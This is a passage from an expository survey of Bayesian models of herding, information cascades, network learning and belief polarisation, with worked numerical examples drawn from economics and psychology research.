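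Herds are much harder to break when Bayesian agents reason about their predecessors in a simplified way. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin in which observers double count evidence because they assume that each predecessor relied only on a private signal. After ten adoptions, this assumption would put a doctor's belief at 0.98 instead of 0.63, and the doctor would need far more than one trial to reconsider. In the same survey, a model by Aislinn Bohren shows that the error has to be fairly large to have this effect. Some people in the model never look at others, so their independent choices keep adding evidence, and observers eventually choose correctly as long as they are roughly right about how common such people are.

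### Better evidence and worse herds

Giving one person better evidence can make the group less accurate. Suppose Ruth's signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%. Tom now sides with Ruth even if his own signal disagrees with hers, so his choice reveals nothing, and everybody copies Ruth. The herd is right 61% of the time instead of 63%. A slightly better public report, released before anyone chooses, would have the same effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example of a rule that limits this kind of influence: the Talmud has judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, vote in order from most junior to most senior.

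A little overconfidence has the opposite effect. If every doctor with balanced evidence trusted their own signal instead of tossing a coin, each of the first two choices would reveal a signal, and the herd would be right 69% of the time. Later doctors would do even better if the first ten chose without seeing one another's choices. The eleventh would then see ten independent choices, add a private signal, and be right 75% of the time. The first ten would do worse as a group, because they couldn't copy.

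Small costs of gathering evidence make matters worse. Suppose each doctor must pay to obtain a signal. Tom knows that his signal could at most offset Ruth's and leave him undecided, so it isn't worth paying for, and he copies her. Everyone else does the same, and the whole profession relies on Ruth's signal.

A finer choice of actions can reveal more about the evidence behind it, but adding options doesn't always help. Suppose the signals are right 70% of the time, and a doctor may give the new treatment to none, half or all of the patients. The loss is the squared distance between that share and the right one. If Ruth follows her signal all the way, her expected loss is 0.30, while treating half gives a certain loss of 0.25. So she treats half whatever her signal, her choice reveals nothing, and every later doctor does the same. With only the two extreme options, the herd's average loss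 would be about 0.16. Five options bring it below 0.04. With very weak signals, right only 51% of the time, even 49 options do no better than three. The loss goes to zero as the number of options grows without limit.

Banerjee's model shows that herds can form even when people have an unlimited range of options. Each person picks a point on a line and earns a reward only by hitting the right point exactly. Some people have a signal, which either gives the right point or is pure noise, and they can't tell which. If somebody has chosen 0.37, there is some chance that 0.37 is exactly right, and practically none that 0.371 is. A person with slight doubts therefore doesn't choose a slightly different point, as someone stating a probability would. They either copy the earlier choice or don't, and the group can settle permanently on a wrong point.

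### Signals of unlimited strength

The cascade among the doctors starts because no single signal can outweigh two adoptions. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 1996) showed that wrong herds can last forever if and only if private signals have bounded strength, meaning there is a ceiling on the likelihood ratio a signal can have. If signals of unlimited strength are possible, however rare, the group almost surely settles on the right choice eventually.

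Suppose each doctor receives a private signal s between 0 and 1, with a likelihood ratio of s/(1 − s) in favour of the new treatment. A signal of 0.6 has a ratio of 1.5, one of 0.99 has a ratio of 99, and the ratio has no upper limit. If earlier choices have made the public odds 10 to 1 that the new treatment is better, the next doctor rejects it only on a signal below 1/11. The chance of such a signal is about 17% if the treatment is worse and 0.8% if it is better. Each adoption therefore still provides some evidence, because the doctor could have refused. A single refusal is strong evidence. It divides the odds by 21, so the next doctor starts from odds of 0.48, which lean against the treatment. A wrong herd will eventually meet such a refusal, and later doctors will know how strong a signal was needed to cause it.

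Smith and Sørensen also distinguished herds from cascades. A herd is a run of people who all do the same thing, and a cascade is a herd whose members would do it whatever their signals. With some bounded signals, a cascade never starts because each person has a small chance of dissenting, but that chance shrinks so quickly that the group can still stay wrong forever.

The practical meaning of the condition is less clear. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish extremely rare, extremely strong signals from signals of limited strength. Learning may also be too slow to make much difference. With some unbounded signals, the expected time until the last wrong choice is infinite. And if every signal costs even a little to obtain, people eventually stop buying them, even when strong signals are possible. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* adds that the condition is the right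 test only when there are two possible states of the world. With more than two, whether a group learns depends on people's preferences and information together.

People may also want different things, and Smith and Sørensen (2000) show that their choices can then stay split forever. Suppose a café is either quiet or lively. Half the town wants a quiet one and half a lively one, and each person has a private signal that is right 60% of the time. If the café is quiet, 60% of the first half and 40% of the second half go in, which is 50% of the town. If it is lively, the percentages swap and the total is still 50%. Someone who counts customers without knowing their tastes learns nothing, so everyone keeps relying on their own signal. To an outsider, the town might look like two camps that refuse to learn from each other, even though nobody has made a reasoning error.

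### Watching only some people

In these models everyone sees every earlier choice. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) lets each person see only some of the people who chose before, possibly selected at random. If signals are unbounded, the group learns the right choice as long as later people almost always see someone from the recent past, which is true in almost any realistic network. The group fails if, say, everybody looks only at the same first five people, because evidence that arrives later then never spreads.

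With bounded signals, groups in most networks still fail, but Acemoglu and colleagues found random networks in which they succeed. This can't happen when everyone sees all earlier choices. The example of the ten doctors who couldn't look suggests how these groups succeed. If a few isolated people keep turning up throughout the sequence, their choices keep revealing new signals, and people who see enough of those choices can correct a wrong herd. A group can therefore benefit from having some poorly connected members.

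### People who watch one another repeatedly

Most people make the same kind of decision repeatedly. Shopkeepers, for example, set prices every week, see their own sales and watch what their rivals charge. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models this with a group of any size. In every period, each person gets a new private signal, chooses an action, and then sees what all the others chose. Everyone picks whatever looks best at the time, without trying to influence what others will reveal later. Each person would eventually learn the truth even alone, because signals keep coming, so the question is how fast the group learns.

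Harel and colleagues measure the speed of learning by how quickly mistakes become rare. After a large number of periods t, the chance that a person acting alone makes the wrong choice is roughly e^(−rt), where r depends on the quality of the signals. If n people share their signals, the rate is n times r, since each period brings n signals instead of one. If they see each other's actions but not each other's signals, the rate never passes a fixed limit, however large n is. For Normal signals, which follow a bell curve centred on one value if the claim is true and on another if it is false, this limit is 4r, so members of even a very large group are eventually more likely to choose wrongly than four people who share their signals.

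The cause is that actions become correlated even though the signals are independent. Suppose that by bad luck everyone starts with the wrong choice. Each person takes the others' choices as evidence and becomes more likely to repeat the mistake, which the others then see. To switch, a person needs private evidence strong enough to outweigh the fact that nobody else has switched. The more readily others would switch, the more their failure to do so counts as evidence for the shared choice, and the stronger the private evidence needed to go against it. The threshold for switching settles where the strength each person needs is consistent with the strength everyone else needs, and it rises steadily over time.

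For Normal signals, Harel and colleagues' formula implies that the bar in a group of 100 rises at 9/11, or 82%, of the average rate at which each person's private evidence for the truth builds up. In a group of ten, the figure is 52%. People can therefore gather a good deal of evidence that the group is wrong and still go along with it. Harel and colleagues prove that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every member's own signals almost certainly point to the right choice, so they would all choose correctly if each forgot what the others had done. Harel and colleagues call this rational groupthink because it needs no wish to conform.

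The chance of such a long wrong consensus limits how fast the group can learn. With Normal signals, a group of n people can learn at most 4n/(1 + √n)² times as fast as one person alone. That limit is 2.3 times for 10 people, 3.3 times for 100 and 3.8 times for 1,000, while groups that shared their signals would learn 10, 100 and 1,000 times as fast.

These figures concern the long run. A large group does very well at the start, because everyone acts on a private signal alone in the first period and their choices reveal a great deal. If 100 people each have a signal that is right 60% of the time, the first-round majority is right about 98% of the time. As the group grows and the signals stay equally good, the chance that everyone chooses correctly in any later period approaches 1. But the group wastes nearly all the evidence that arrives after the first period.

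To see whether the early periods can also go badly, Harel and colleagues made each person's signal weaker as the group grew, keeping the group's total evidence per period equal to one Normal signal that is right 84% of the time. Over any fixed number of periods, almost everyone in a large enough group then follows the first-round majority, which is right at most 84% of the time. People who pooled their signals would be right about 98% of the time after four periods. This setup, with signals that weaken as the group grows, seems the better model of a large public whose members each know very little.

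### Networks and patient people

Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, extend the limit to groups in which people see only their neighbours and can plan ahead. A patient person may make a choice that looks worse now to get neighbours to reveal more later. The network must be strongly connected, meaning that information can travel from anyone to anyone else, directly or through others.

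The limit is twice the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio that a signal can have. When signals are right 90% of the time, this is less than ten times the speed of one person, so a network of 1,000 learns no faster than ten people who share their signals, and at least 99% of the evidence is lost. The limit is looser for weaker signals, at about 40 times the speed of one person when signals are right 60% of the time. A result by Harel and colleagues lowers this to about four times if everyone sees everyone and nobody plans ahead.

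The proof is by contradiction. In a strongly connected network everyone learns at the same speed in the long run, because anyone can copy a neighbour's last choice. Suppose that speed were above the limit. The evidence from other people's choices would then grow faster than private evidence can, and eventually everyone would ignore their own signals. But then nobody's choices would reveal anything new, so the evidence from choices couldn't keep growing that fast. The limit still holds when people plan ahead, because they eventually become so sure of the answer that they would lose more from a deliberately bad choice than they could gain from what it taught them.

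A network that isn't strongly connected can have a few fast learners. If one person watches everyone and the others watch no one, the watcher sees an independent choice from each person in every period and learns faster the larger the group is. The others learn only as fast as they would alone. Huang and colleagues prove that the limit applies to some members of every finite network.

They also checked the early periods for people who stand in a line, see only the person on each side and don't plan ahead. In each of the first ten periods, these people made more mistakes than five people who shared their signals would have made. For patient people, nobody knows how long it takes before the limit matters. It also isn't known whether two people who watch each other learn faster in the long run than one person alone. The theorems therefore limit what a group can gain from watching, but they don't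 show how close a real group would come to that limit.

### When large networks find the truth

*Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2012) gives a more hopeful result. In its model, each person gets a single signal at the start, then repeatedly chooses whichever answer looks more likely while watching their neighbours do the same. If neighbours always watch each other, the probability that everyone ends up with the right answer approaches 1 as the network grows. This holds whatever the shape of the network, and even for bounded signals, which allow permanent wrong herds when people choose only once. The signals must vary smoothly enough that nobody's initial evidence is ever exactly balanced.

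The argument is easiest to follow on an endless square grid where everyone watches four neighbours. Neighbours eventually choose alike, so everyone settles on the same answer. Suppose nearly everyone has settled by period 50, and take two people more than 100 steps apart. No signal can have reached both of them, so their answers are independent given the truth, yet they almost always match. If each had a 10% chance of being wrong, they would differ 18% of the time. Independent answers can almost always match only if the truth nearly determines each one, and since the signals favour the truth, the answer people settle on must be the right one.

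The argument fails when a few people influence everyone but observe few of them in return. Mossel and colleagues give the example of a royal family of five who all watch one another, while a large public watches them. Members of the public also watch their next-door neighbours, and one royal watches one commoner. If each signal is right 60% of the time, all five royals start out wrong about 1% of the time. Each commoner then sees five wrong choices and has at most three signals to weigh against them, their own and those of two neighbours, so the commoners copy the royals. This 1% chance of lasting error remains however large the public is, even though the public's pooled signals would easily settle the question.

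*Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2012) shows that people who plan ahead reach the truth in large networks if nobody watches more than some fixed number of people and there is always a short route back from the person watched to the watcher. The paper calls such networks egalitarian. When one person watches very many others, patience can do harm. In one example, a king connected to very many subjects threatens to stop passing on what he learns if they act on their own signals. They ignore their signals to keep receiving his information, so he never learns what they know. Impatient subjects would have acted on their signals, and the whole network would probably have found the truth. The paper acknowledges that the example depends on a threat the king might have no reason to carry out, and it presents all its results as benchmarks rather than predictions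 about real people.

The hopeful and gloomy theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions and ask different questions. Herding models let each person choose once, so people who choose early can never benefit from what later people know. When people choose repeatedly and watch each other, evidence from far away can correct an early mistake. Mossel and colleagues give each person one signal and ask whether the final answer is right as the group grows. Harel, Huang and their colleagues keep the group fixed, give it new signals forever, and ask how fast the remaining mistakes disappear. A large group may well find the truth while making very poor use of its evidence.

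*From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* shows that common knowledge of everyone's preferred action is enough for a large group to learn the truth if signals are unbounded, but not in general.

### Giving reasons

A serious objection to the theory is that real people can talk. A doctor who wonders why Ruth adopted a treatment can ask her. If everyone passed on all their signals, the group would converge on the right choice. In the sequence of doctors, it would be enough for each doctor to state a probability as well as choosing. The hundredth doctor's probability would then be the posterior given all 100 signals, and following it would be right about 98% of the time.

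Bikhchandani and colleagues reply that people seldom pass on everything they know. They typically give one or two reasons for a choice and leave out most of what they heard from others. Casual reports can be as coarse as actions, such as answering "Yeah" when asked whether a film is worth seeing. Even if each doctor could learn the previous doctor's private signal as well as seeing all the choices, wrong cascades would still form and could last forever. The extra signal is like a somewhat better signal of one's own, so a cascade needs more evidence to start, but the evidence from earlier choices still comes to outweigh both signals.

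A similar problem arises when learning a predecessor's full belief takes a little effort. People make the effort while opinion is unsettled. Once the previous person is probably right, copying that person is better than asking, and from then on nobody passes on any reasons.

People who can see how earlier choices turned out may still settle on the worse option. Suppose option A always pays 1 or always pays −1, option B always pays 2 or always pays −2, and everyone can see all past payoffs. If early signals favour A and it pays 1, people may keep choosing it and never find out whether B pays 2. The first person to try B would bear the whole risk, while most of the benefit of knowing its payoff would go to others.

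The objection therefore limits where the theorems apply but doesn't refute them. They fit badly where colleagues discuss a case at length and each says how confident they are and why. They fit better where people see little beyond others' choices, as with customers, investors or the patients in a study cited by Bikhchandani and colleagues. Those patients refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them. The laboratory experiments described later examine how much people actually infer from others' choices.

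## Theorems on shared evidence: when it drives Bayesian agents apart

People in the herding models go wrong because they can't see one another's evidence. But even when rational people read the same studies and watch the same debates, their opinions can move further apart. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have worked out several conditions under which this happens. Unless stated otherwise, the agents in this section are full Bayesian agents. They learn only from the shared evidence, not from each other, and most of them start from different priors.

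### The death-penalty experiment

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students. Half supported capital punishment and thought it deterred murder, and half opposed it and doubted that it did. All read about two invented studies, one finding a deterrent effect and the other finding none, with criticisms of each. They then rated, on a scale from −8 to +8, how far their opinions had moved. On average, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Each side also found the study that agreed with it more convincing.

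Lord and colleagues accepted that people can reasonably doubt a study that conflicts with what they already know. They objected to people then using the discounted evidence to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it. In 1982 the psychologists Ross and Anderson called this behaviour contrary to "any normative strategy imaginable" for using new evidence.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, suppose that researchers' expectations affect their results. If the prevailing view among experts is right, a study has a 90% chance of finding the truth. If it is wrong, the researchers' bias counteracts the truth, and a study is equally likely to support either view. The probability that two studies conflict in a given order is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong, so conflicting studies are evidence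 that the experts are wrong.

Alice assigns probability 0.80 to a deterrent effect and only 0.20 to the experts believing in one. Bob's figures are the reverse, so both think the experts probably disagree with them. For Alice, the conflicting studies have probability 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218 if capital punishment deters murder and 0.122 if it doesn't. Her likelihood ratio is about 1.8, and she moves from 0.80 to 0.88. For Bob the two probabilities are swapped, and he moves from 0.20 to 0.12. They agree completely about how studies come to have the results they do, and each uses their prior only once.

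The model also fits most of what happened halfway through the experiment, when students had read only one study and both groups generally moved toward its result. But nobody knows whether the students had any such theory about expert opinion. Jern and colleagues say that their assumptions go beyond the materials the students read, and they claim only that the experiment doesn't by itself show irrationality.

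### What unlimited evidence would do

Two studies are very little evidence, and enough evidence is usually expected to outweigh a difference in priors. Suppose Ruth gives a claim a probability of 0.90 and Tom gives it 0.10, and both see the same stream of signals that are right 60% of the time. If the claim is true, 100 signals will on average include 20 more for it than against it. A surplus of 20 multiplies both agents' odds by about 3,300, which takes Ruth above 0.9999 and Tom to 0.997. Her odds are still 81 times his, but both are now nearly certain that the claim is true.

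David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. They measured disagreement by the largest gap between two agents' probabilities for any claim. Suppose Ruth and Tom see the same growing stream of evidence, which would eventually settle every question they have opinions about. Suppose also that Ruth gives probability 0 to everything to which Tom gives probability 0, a condition called absolute continuity. Ruth is then certain that the largest gap between their probabilities will shrink to zero. She could still be wrong if the truth is something to which she gave probability 0.

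Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* analyses what happens without absolute continuity. Suppose Tom is certain that a coin is fair, while Ruth gives probability 0.7 to the coin being fair and 0.3 to it landing heads 60% of the time. Both consider every finite run of tosses possible, so both can always update. If the coin is fair, Ruth will come to agree with Tom. If it lands heads 60% of the time, she will become sure of that while Tom remains sure that it is fair. Ruth should therefore give probability 0.7 to eventual agreement and 0.3 to complete opposition.

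Nielsen and Stewart's consensus-or-polarisation law generalises this example. Any prior of Ruth's can be split into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Tom's prior and a part that Tom rules out entirely. The weight on the first part is her probability that the largest gap between her and Tom will shrink to 0, and the weight on the second is her probability that it will grow to 1. She therefore gives probability 0 to any other outcome, such as a gap that settles at 0.6.

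Lasting disagreement can arise even if Tom is less dogmatic and gives some probability to a biased coin, because, as Nielsen and Stewart point out, nobody can give positive probability to every possibility when there are as many possibilities as points on a line. If Tom spreads his probability evenly over all possible biases, he gives probability 0 to a bias of exactly 60%. Suppose Ruth puts 0.3 on exactly 60% and spreads the rest evenly, and that 60% is correct. She will become almost certain of that figure, while Tom's probability for it stays at 0, so by this measure they end up completely opposed. But Tom's best estimate of the bias will also approach 60%, and the two will offer nearly the same odds on the next toss. The law therefore refutes the claim that shared evidence always brings rational people to agree, although the remaining disagreement can be about something that makes no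 practical difference.

### When one piece of evidence moves people in opposite directions

Most disputes involve too little evidence for long-run results to apply. Nielsen and Stewart state that, after any finite amount of evidence, two people with opposing views both become more confident exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person who starts with the lower probability and above 1 for the person who starts with the higher one. This follows directly from the odds form of Bayes' rule, but it leaves open how two reasonable people could have such different likelihood ratios.

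Nielsen and Stewart give the example of two polling experts and an election with four candidates, two from each party.

| | Candidate 1 (first party) | Candidate 2 (first party) | Candidate 3 (second party) | Candidate 4 (second party) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert's probability of winning | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second expert's probability of winning | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning the election, and the second expert gives it 7/12. Then both learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries. The first expert thinks candidate 1 is the weaker of the first party's candidates and candidate 3 is the strongest of all, and so lowers the first party's chance to 1/3. The second expert thinks candidate 1 is the strongest of all, and so raises the first party's chance to 2/3. The likelihood ratio of the primary results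 for a first-party win is 0.7 for the first expert and 1/0.7, about 1.43, for the second.

The same evidence can even split people who agree about a claim. Suppose Ruth thinks it 10% likely that a certain politician is corrupt, and Tom thinks it 90% likely. Someone will toss a fair coin, and the claim is that it lands heads if the politician is corrupt and tails if not. Both give this claim probability 0.50. If the coin lands heads, the claim is true only if the politician is corrupt, so Ruth moves to 0.10 and Tom to 0.90. If it lands tails, Ruth moves to 0.90 and Tom to 0.10. Either way, they end up far apart on the claim because they already disagreed about the politician, although the toss gives them no evidence about him.

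Whether people have diverged can thus depend on the claim in question. In the election example, the largest gap between the experts on any claim is 1/3 both before and after the primaries. Nielsen and Stewart also give a version in which the experts move further apart about which party will win, while their largest gap on any claim falls from 5/8 to 1/3.

In all these cases, the meaning of the evidence depends on a second question. In Jern and colleagues' chess example, two people glance at an unfinished game and agree that white is winning, but draw opposite conclusions about which player is stronger because they have different beliefs about who is playing white. Jern and colleagues' paper also proves that people who agree on how the variables are connected can't update in opposite directions, either away from or towards each other, if their other beliefs affect how likely the evidence is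 only through the claim itself. So anyone who accepts that the same report can rationally make a believer and a sceptic both more moderate should also accept that, in a problem with the same structure, they could both become more extreme.

### The limit on questions with one dimension

If two Bayesian agents agree on how likely the evidence is under each possible answer to a question, and there are only two possible answers, the evidence can't move them in opposite directions, because they have the same likelihood ratio. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, extended this to questions whose possible answers form a finite scale, such as a child's reading ability. Under their strict definition of polarisation, one person must start out with a higher belief than the other, and after both see the same evidence, the higher belief must have moved up and the lower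 one down. One belief is higher than another if it gives at least as much probability to the answer being above any given point on the scale. They proved that this kind of polarisation can't happen to two people who use Bayes' rule, agree on the probability of the evidence under each answer, and regard the same answers as possible.

The proof starts from the two ends of the scale. A person's probability for an answer rises if the evidence is more likely under that answer than the person expected overall, and falls if it is less likely. If the lower person moves down, their probability for the lowest answer can't fall and their probability for the highest can't rise, so the evidence must be at least as likely under the lowest answer as under the highest. If the higher person moves up, the reverse must hold. Since the two agree on how likely the evidence is under each answer, it must be equally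 likely at both ends, and as likely as each person expected. Neither person's probability for either end then changes. The same argument applies to the next answers in from the ends, and so on, so none of their probabilities change.

The limit is narrower than it seems, because a question that sounds yes-or-no may have answers on a scale. Jern and colleagues use this to give a second interpretation of the death-penalty experiment. Suppose the deterrent effect may be very weak, fairly weak, fairly strong or very strong. Alice gives these probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and Bob gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A study finds the true strength 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Both read one study that found a very weak effect and one that found a very strong effect.

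Each thinks the study at the other end of the scale was probably the mistaken one. Alice's probability that the effect is at least fairly strong rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Their answers to a questionnaire only about whether capital punishment deters murder would therefore move in opposite directions. But Bob's probability for a very strong effect also rises, from 0.10 to 0.13, because the evidence favours both ends of the scale over the middle. His beliefs haven't shifted down across the whole scale, so this isn't polarisation by Baliga and colleagues' definition.

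Baliga and colleagues also show that people who dislike being unsure of the probabilities can polarise. Before the evidence arrives, these people plan a response to each possible result that hedges against this uncertainty, and they later revise their beliefs to stick to the plan. Even a neutral signal can then move people with sufficiently extreme and opposite views further apart. These agents depart from Bayes' rule, so this result doesn't weaken the theorem about Bayesians.

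### Several issues at once

The theorem seems to rule out clear divergence on a single issue, but political opinions cover many issues. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) shows that two Bayesians can diverge on every issue at once while agreeing on how likely the evidence is under every combination of answers.

Suppose two people want to know whether liberal or conservative policies are best on the economy and on immigration. Ruth gives probability 3/8 to liberal policies being best on both, 1/4 to each of the two mixed combinations, and 1/8 to conservative policies being best on both. Tom's probabilities are the mirror image. Ruth's probability for the liberal answer is therefore 5/8 on each issue, and Tom's is 3/8. They now learn that the same side's policies are best on both issues, but not which side's. Ruth had thought liberal policies three times as likely as conservative ones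 to be best on both, so her probability for the liberal answer rises to 3/4 on each issue. Tom's falls to 1/4. More evidence of the same kind won't bring them closer together, because it doesn't favour either side.

If they had instead learned that one answer is liberal and the other conservative, both would have moved to 1/2 on each issue and agreed. Before the evidence arrives, each thinks the two results equally likely. The gap between them on each issue starts at 1/4 and becomes either 1/2 or 0, so on average it doesn't change. Neither can predict which way their own opinion will move. The next section asks whether polarisation that people can predict could be rational.

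Danenberg works out which kinds of lasting evidence can separate people in this way when there are two issues. The evidence must leave both extremes possible on each issue but rule out some combinations that include an extreme. It must not clearly favour one end of the scale overall or pair the high end of one issue with the low end of the other. If each issue has only two possible answers, the evidence must be that the answers go together, but with more answers other evidence also qualifies. For example, ruling out the two combinations that are extreme in the same direction on both issues is enough, although this weakens the link between the issues.

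Danenberg suggests that people may learn such links when they come to see some combinations of views, such as Marxist economics and strict social traditionalism, as inconsistent. This is plausible for positions that depend on a shared principle. But most of the alignment that surveys record is only in which opinions people hold together. Learning that most people who favour one liberal policy also favour another isn't evidence that the policies are right or wrong together, unless those people's opinions are a guide to the truth.

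Stricter kinds of divergence require Ruth and Tom to move apart on combinations of issues as well as on each issue separately.

| What the two people must diverge on | After one piece of evidence | After unlimited evidence from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Each issue separately | possible | possible |
| Also every claim that the answers to several issues are all towards the same given end | possible | impossible |
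| Also every other claim that leans towards that end, such as "at least one answer is conservative" | impossible | impossible |

The example shows why the second row is harder to satisfy than the first. Ruth becomes more liberal on each issue, but her probability that conservative policies are best on *both* doubles, from 1/8 to 1/4. Unlimited evidence always eventually rules out some combinations of answers, which makes every remaining combination more probable for everyone. Ruth and Tom must therefore move in the same direction on whether conservative policies are best on both issues.

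A single piece of evidence can separate them on that claim too, if it is possible under both matching pairs but more likely under one. Suppose the evidence is certain to appear if both answers are liberal, has a 50% chance of appearing if both are conservative, and can't appear otherwise. Someone who was nearly sure that both are liberal becomes less confident that both are conservative after seeing it. Someone who thought a mixed combination likely may become more confident that both are conservative, because the evidence rules out the mixed combinations. But further evidence from the same source would eventually show which pair is right.

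The third row fails for the same reason as in one dimension, with the all-liberal and all-conservative combinations as the two ends of the scale. Surveys usually ask about issues one at a time, so most reported polarisation belongs in the first row, where Bayes' rule excludes the least. If a survey found that people with access to the same evidence also diverged on every combination of issues, that would be much harder to explain as Bayesian updating.

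### Doubt about how to read the evidence

The results so far assume that everyone agrees on how likely the evidence is under each possible state of the world. People are often unsure of these likelihoods, and Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning*, prove that even vanishingly small doubt about them can leave people with substantially different beliefs after infinitely many signals.

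A small example shows how this can happen. Ruth is 99% sure that a source is right 60% of the time, and Tom is 99% sure that it is right 70% of the time. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over every reliability from 0 to 100%. Both start by giving a claim a probability of 0.50, and 60% of the source's signals support it. Ruth expected this if the claim was true, so she becomes almost certain of it. Tom also reaches about 0.99 after 100 signals. But as the signals accumulate, they fit a 70% reliability worse and worse. His probability falls to 0.54 after 400 signals and eventually returns to 0.50.

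By then Tom has given up on 70%, which leaves two explanations. Either the claim is true and the source is right 60% of the time, or the claim is false and the source is right 40% of the time. Because his doubt was spread evenly, he started out considering these equally likely, and no further signals can separate them. If his doubt had been one in a million, he would still have returned to 0.50, but later. If he had had no doubt at all, he would have agreed with Ruth.

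The outcome depends on how likely Tom thinks each possible reliability is. If he had thought a reliability of 60% ten times as likely as one of 40%, he would have ended at 0.91. Acemoglu and colleagues also work out when a small amount of uncertainty is enough to cause significant disagreement. Their result doesn't show that every small doubt has this effect, and Tom needs hundreds of signals from one unchanging source before his doubt matters.

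Doubt about a source's bias can matter much sooner. In the model in Suen's *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (2025), every report is the sum of the truth, a constant bias and random error. The errors average out over many reports but the bias doesn't, so people learn only the sum of the truth and the bias. Suppose reports on a vaccine put its effectiveness at 80% on average. Ruth had expected an effectiveness of 60% and no bias. Tom had expected 40%, and thought the source exaggerated by 50 points. Both were as unsure about the vaccine as about the bias, and saw no connection between the two, so each attributes half of any surprise to the vaccine. The reports are 20 points higher than Ruth expected, so she moves up to 70%. They are 10 points lower than the 90% Tom expected, so he moves down to 35%.

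Further reports will not change these figures, even if the source is perfectly honest. If both had expected no bias but been equally unsure about it, Tom would have moved up to 60%, and the gap would have halved to 10 points and stayed there. Suen also describes people who suspect that a source exaggerates most when the truth is worst, so a very good report can make them think less of the vaccine.

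*Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2018) studies simplified Bayesian agents who do not keep track of how their doubts about a source relate to their opinions about the world. They keep a separate probability for each question and treat the answers as unrelated when the next piece of evidence arrives. In the paper's example, a liberal and a conservative watch bad news about the country under a conservative government. The news suggests either that the country is doing badly and the media are truthful, or that the country is doing well and the media are biased.

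Suppose for simplicity that bad news can appear only in these two cases. The liberal gives probability 0.8 both to the country doing badly and to the media being truthful, and the conservative gives each 0.2. After one bad report, the liberal moves to 0.94 on both questions and the conservative to 0.06, whether they are full or simplified Bayesian agents. Full Bayesian agents learn nothing from a second identical report, since they already know that one of the two cases holds. Simplified agents have forgotten this, so they update again and move beyond 0.99 and below 0.01. This is a form of double counting that comes from the agent's own memory rather than from other people.

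If both then learn for certain that the media are truthful, the full Bayesian conservative concludes at once that the country is doing badly. The simplified one treats the two questions as unrelated, so its probability that the country is doing badly stays below 0.01. In Loh and Phelan's model, simplified agents can disagree forever even when the competing explanations predict different long-run patterns of evidence, which would let full Bayesian agents learn the truth.

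### From pairs of people to whole groups

Most of these theorems concern two people, whereas an experiment like that of Lord and colleagues compares groups. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, argue that this difference is crucial. It is easy to explain how two particular people could react to the same evidence in opposite ways, but harder to explain why supporters of a view should systematically react one way and opponents the other. The paper's agents have a common prior but different private information, and they use Bayes' rule correctly.

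Two people in this model can diverge if the evidence favours the claim under one answer to a side question and counts against it under the other. Benoît and Dubra call such evidence equivocal, but they also found a subtler case. In their example, capital punishment either prevents a tenth of the rises in murder that would otherwise happen or has no effect. The side question is why states adopt it. Murders would have risen anyway in 80% of these states if they adopt it because of crime trends, and in 10% if they adopt it for political reasons.

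A rise in murders after a state adopts the penalty then counts slightly against deterrence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, whether or not states adopt the penalty because of crime trends. But it is strong evidence that they do. Suppose earlier evidence has led Ruth to link the two questions, so that she gives probability 0.4 to capital punishment deterring murder and states responding to crime trends, 0.4 to neither, and 0.1 to each of the other combinations. The evidence raises her probability of deterrence from 0.50 to 0.71. Tom links the questions the opposite way, and his probability falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

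Benoît and Dubra use a 1991 study by the psychologist Scott Plous to explain why groups diverge. Supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence read about a false alarm that had put American forces on heightened alert for three minutes before officials caught the mistake. Supporters became more confident that deterrence was safe, and opponents became less confident. People could read the article either way, because the alarm system had failed but the safeguards had worked. Most participants had already heard of the incident.

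Suppose half the population is sure that safeguards matter most, and the other half is sure that preventing the initial failure matters most. Everyone starts with a probability of 0.50 that deterrence is safe. When they first hear of a near miss, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 for the first half and 1/1.5 for the second, so they move to 0.60 and 0.40. A psychologist who met them at this point would call them supporters and opponents of deterrence. A second, similar story then moves them to 0.69 and 0.31. The groups polarise because their views about safeguards shaped both the opinions they held before the second story and their reactions to it.

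If people had instead formed their opinions on unrelated evidence, each camp would contain equal numbers of both kinds of people. The second story would move half the supporters from 0.60 to 0.69 and the other half to 0.50, leaving their average at about 0.60. The opponents' average would stay at about 0.40. Many pairs of people would move apart even though the group averages would not.

The theory therefore predicts that evidence unlike anything people have seen before shouldn't polarise a population. A theory that people twist evidence to suit their views predicts polarisation there too, so an experiment with such evidence could best distinguish the two theories. Benoît and Dubra also predict that polarisation will be greatest among people with strong opinions and among experts who know the same body of evidence but disagree about it. These predictions are less useful as tests, since biased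 reasoning could produce the same patterns. Beliefs in their model converge in the long run, although particular pieces of evidence can still polarise the population along the way.

### How often this happens

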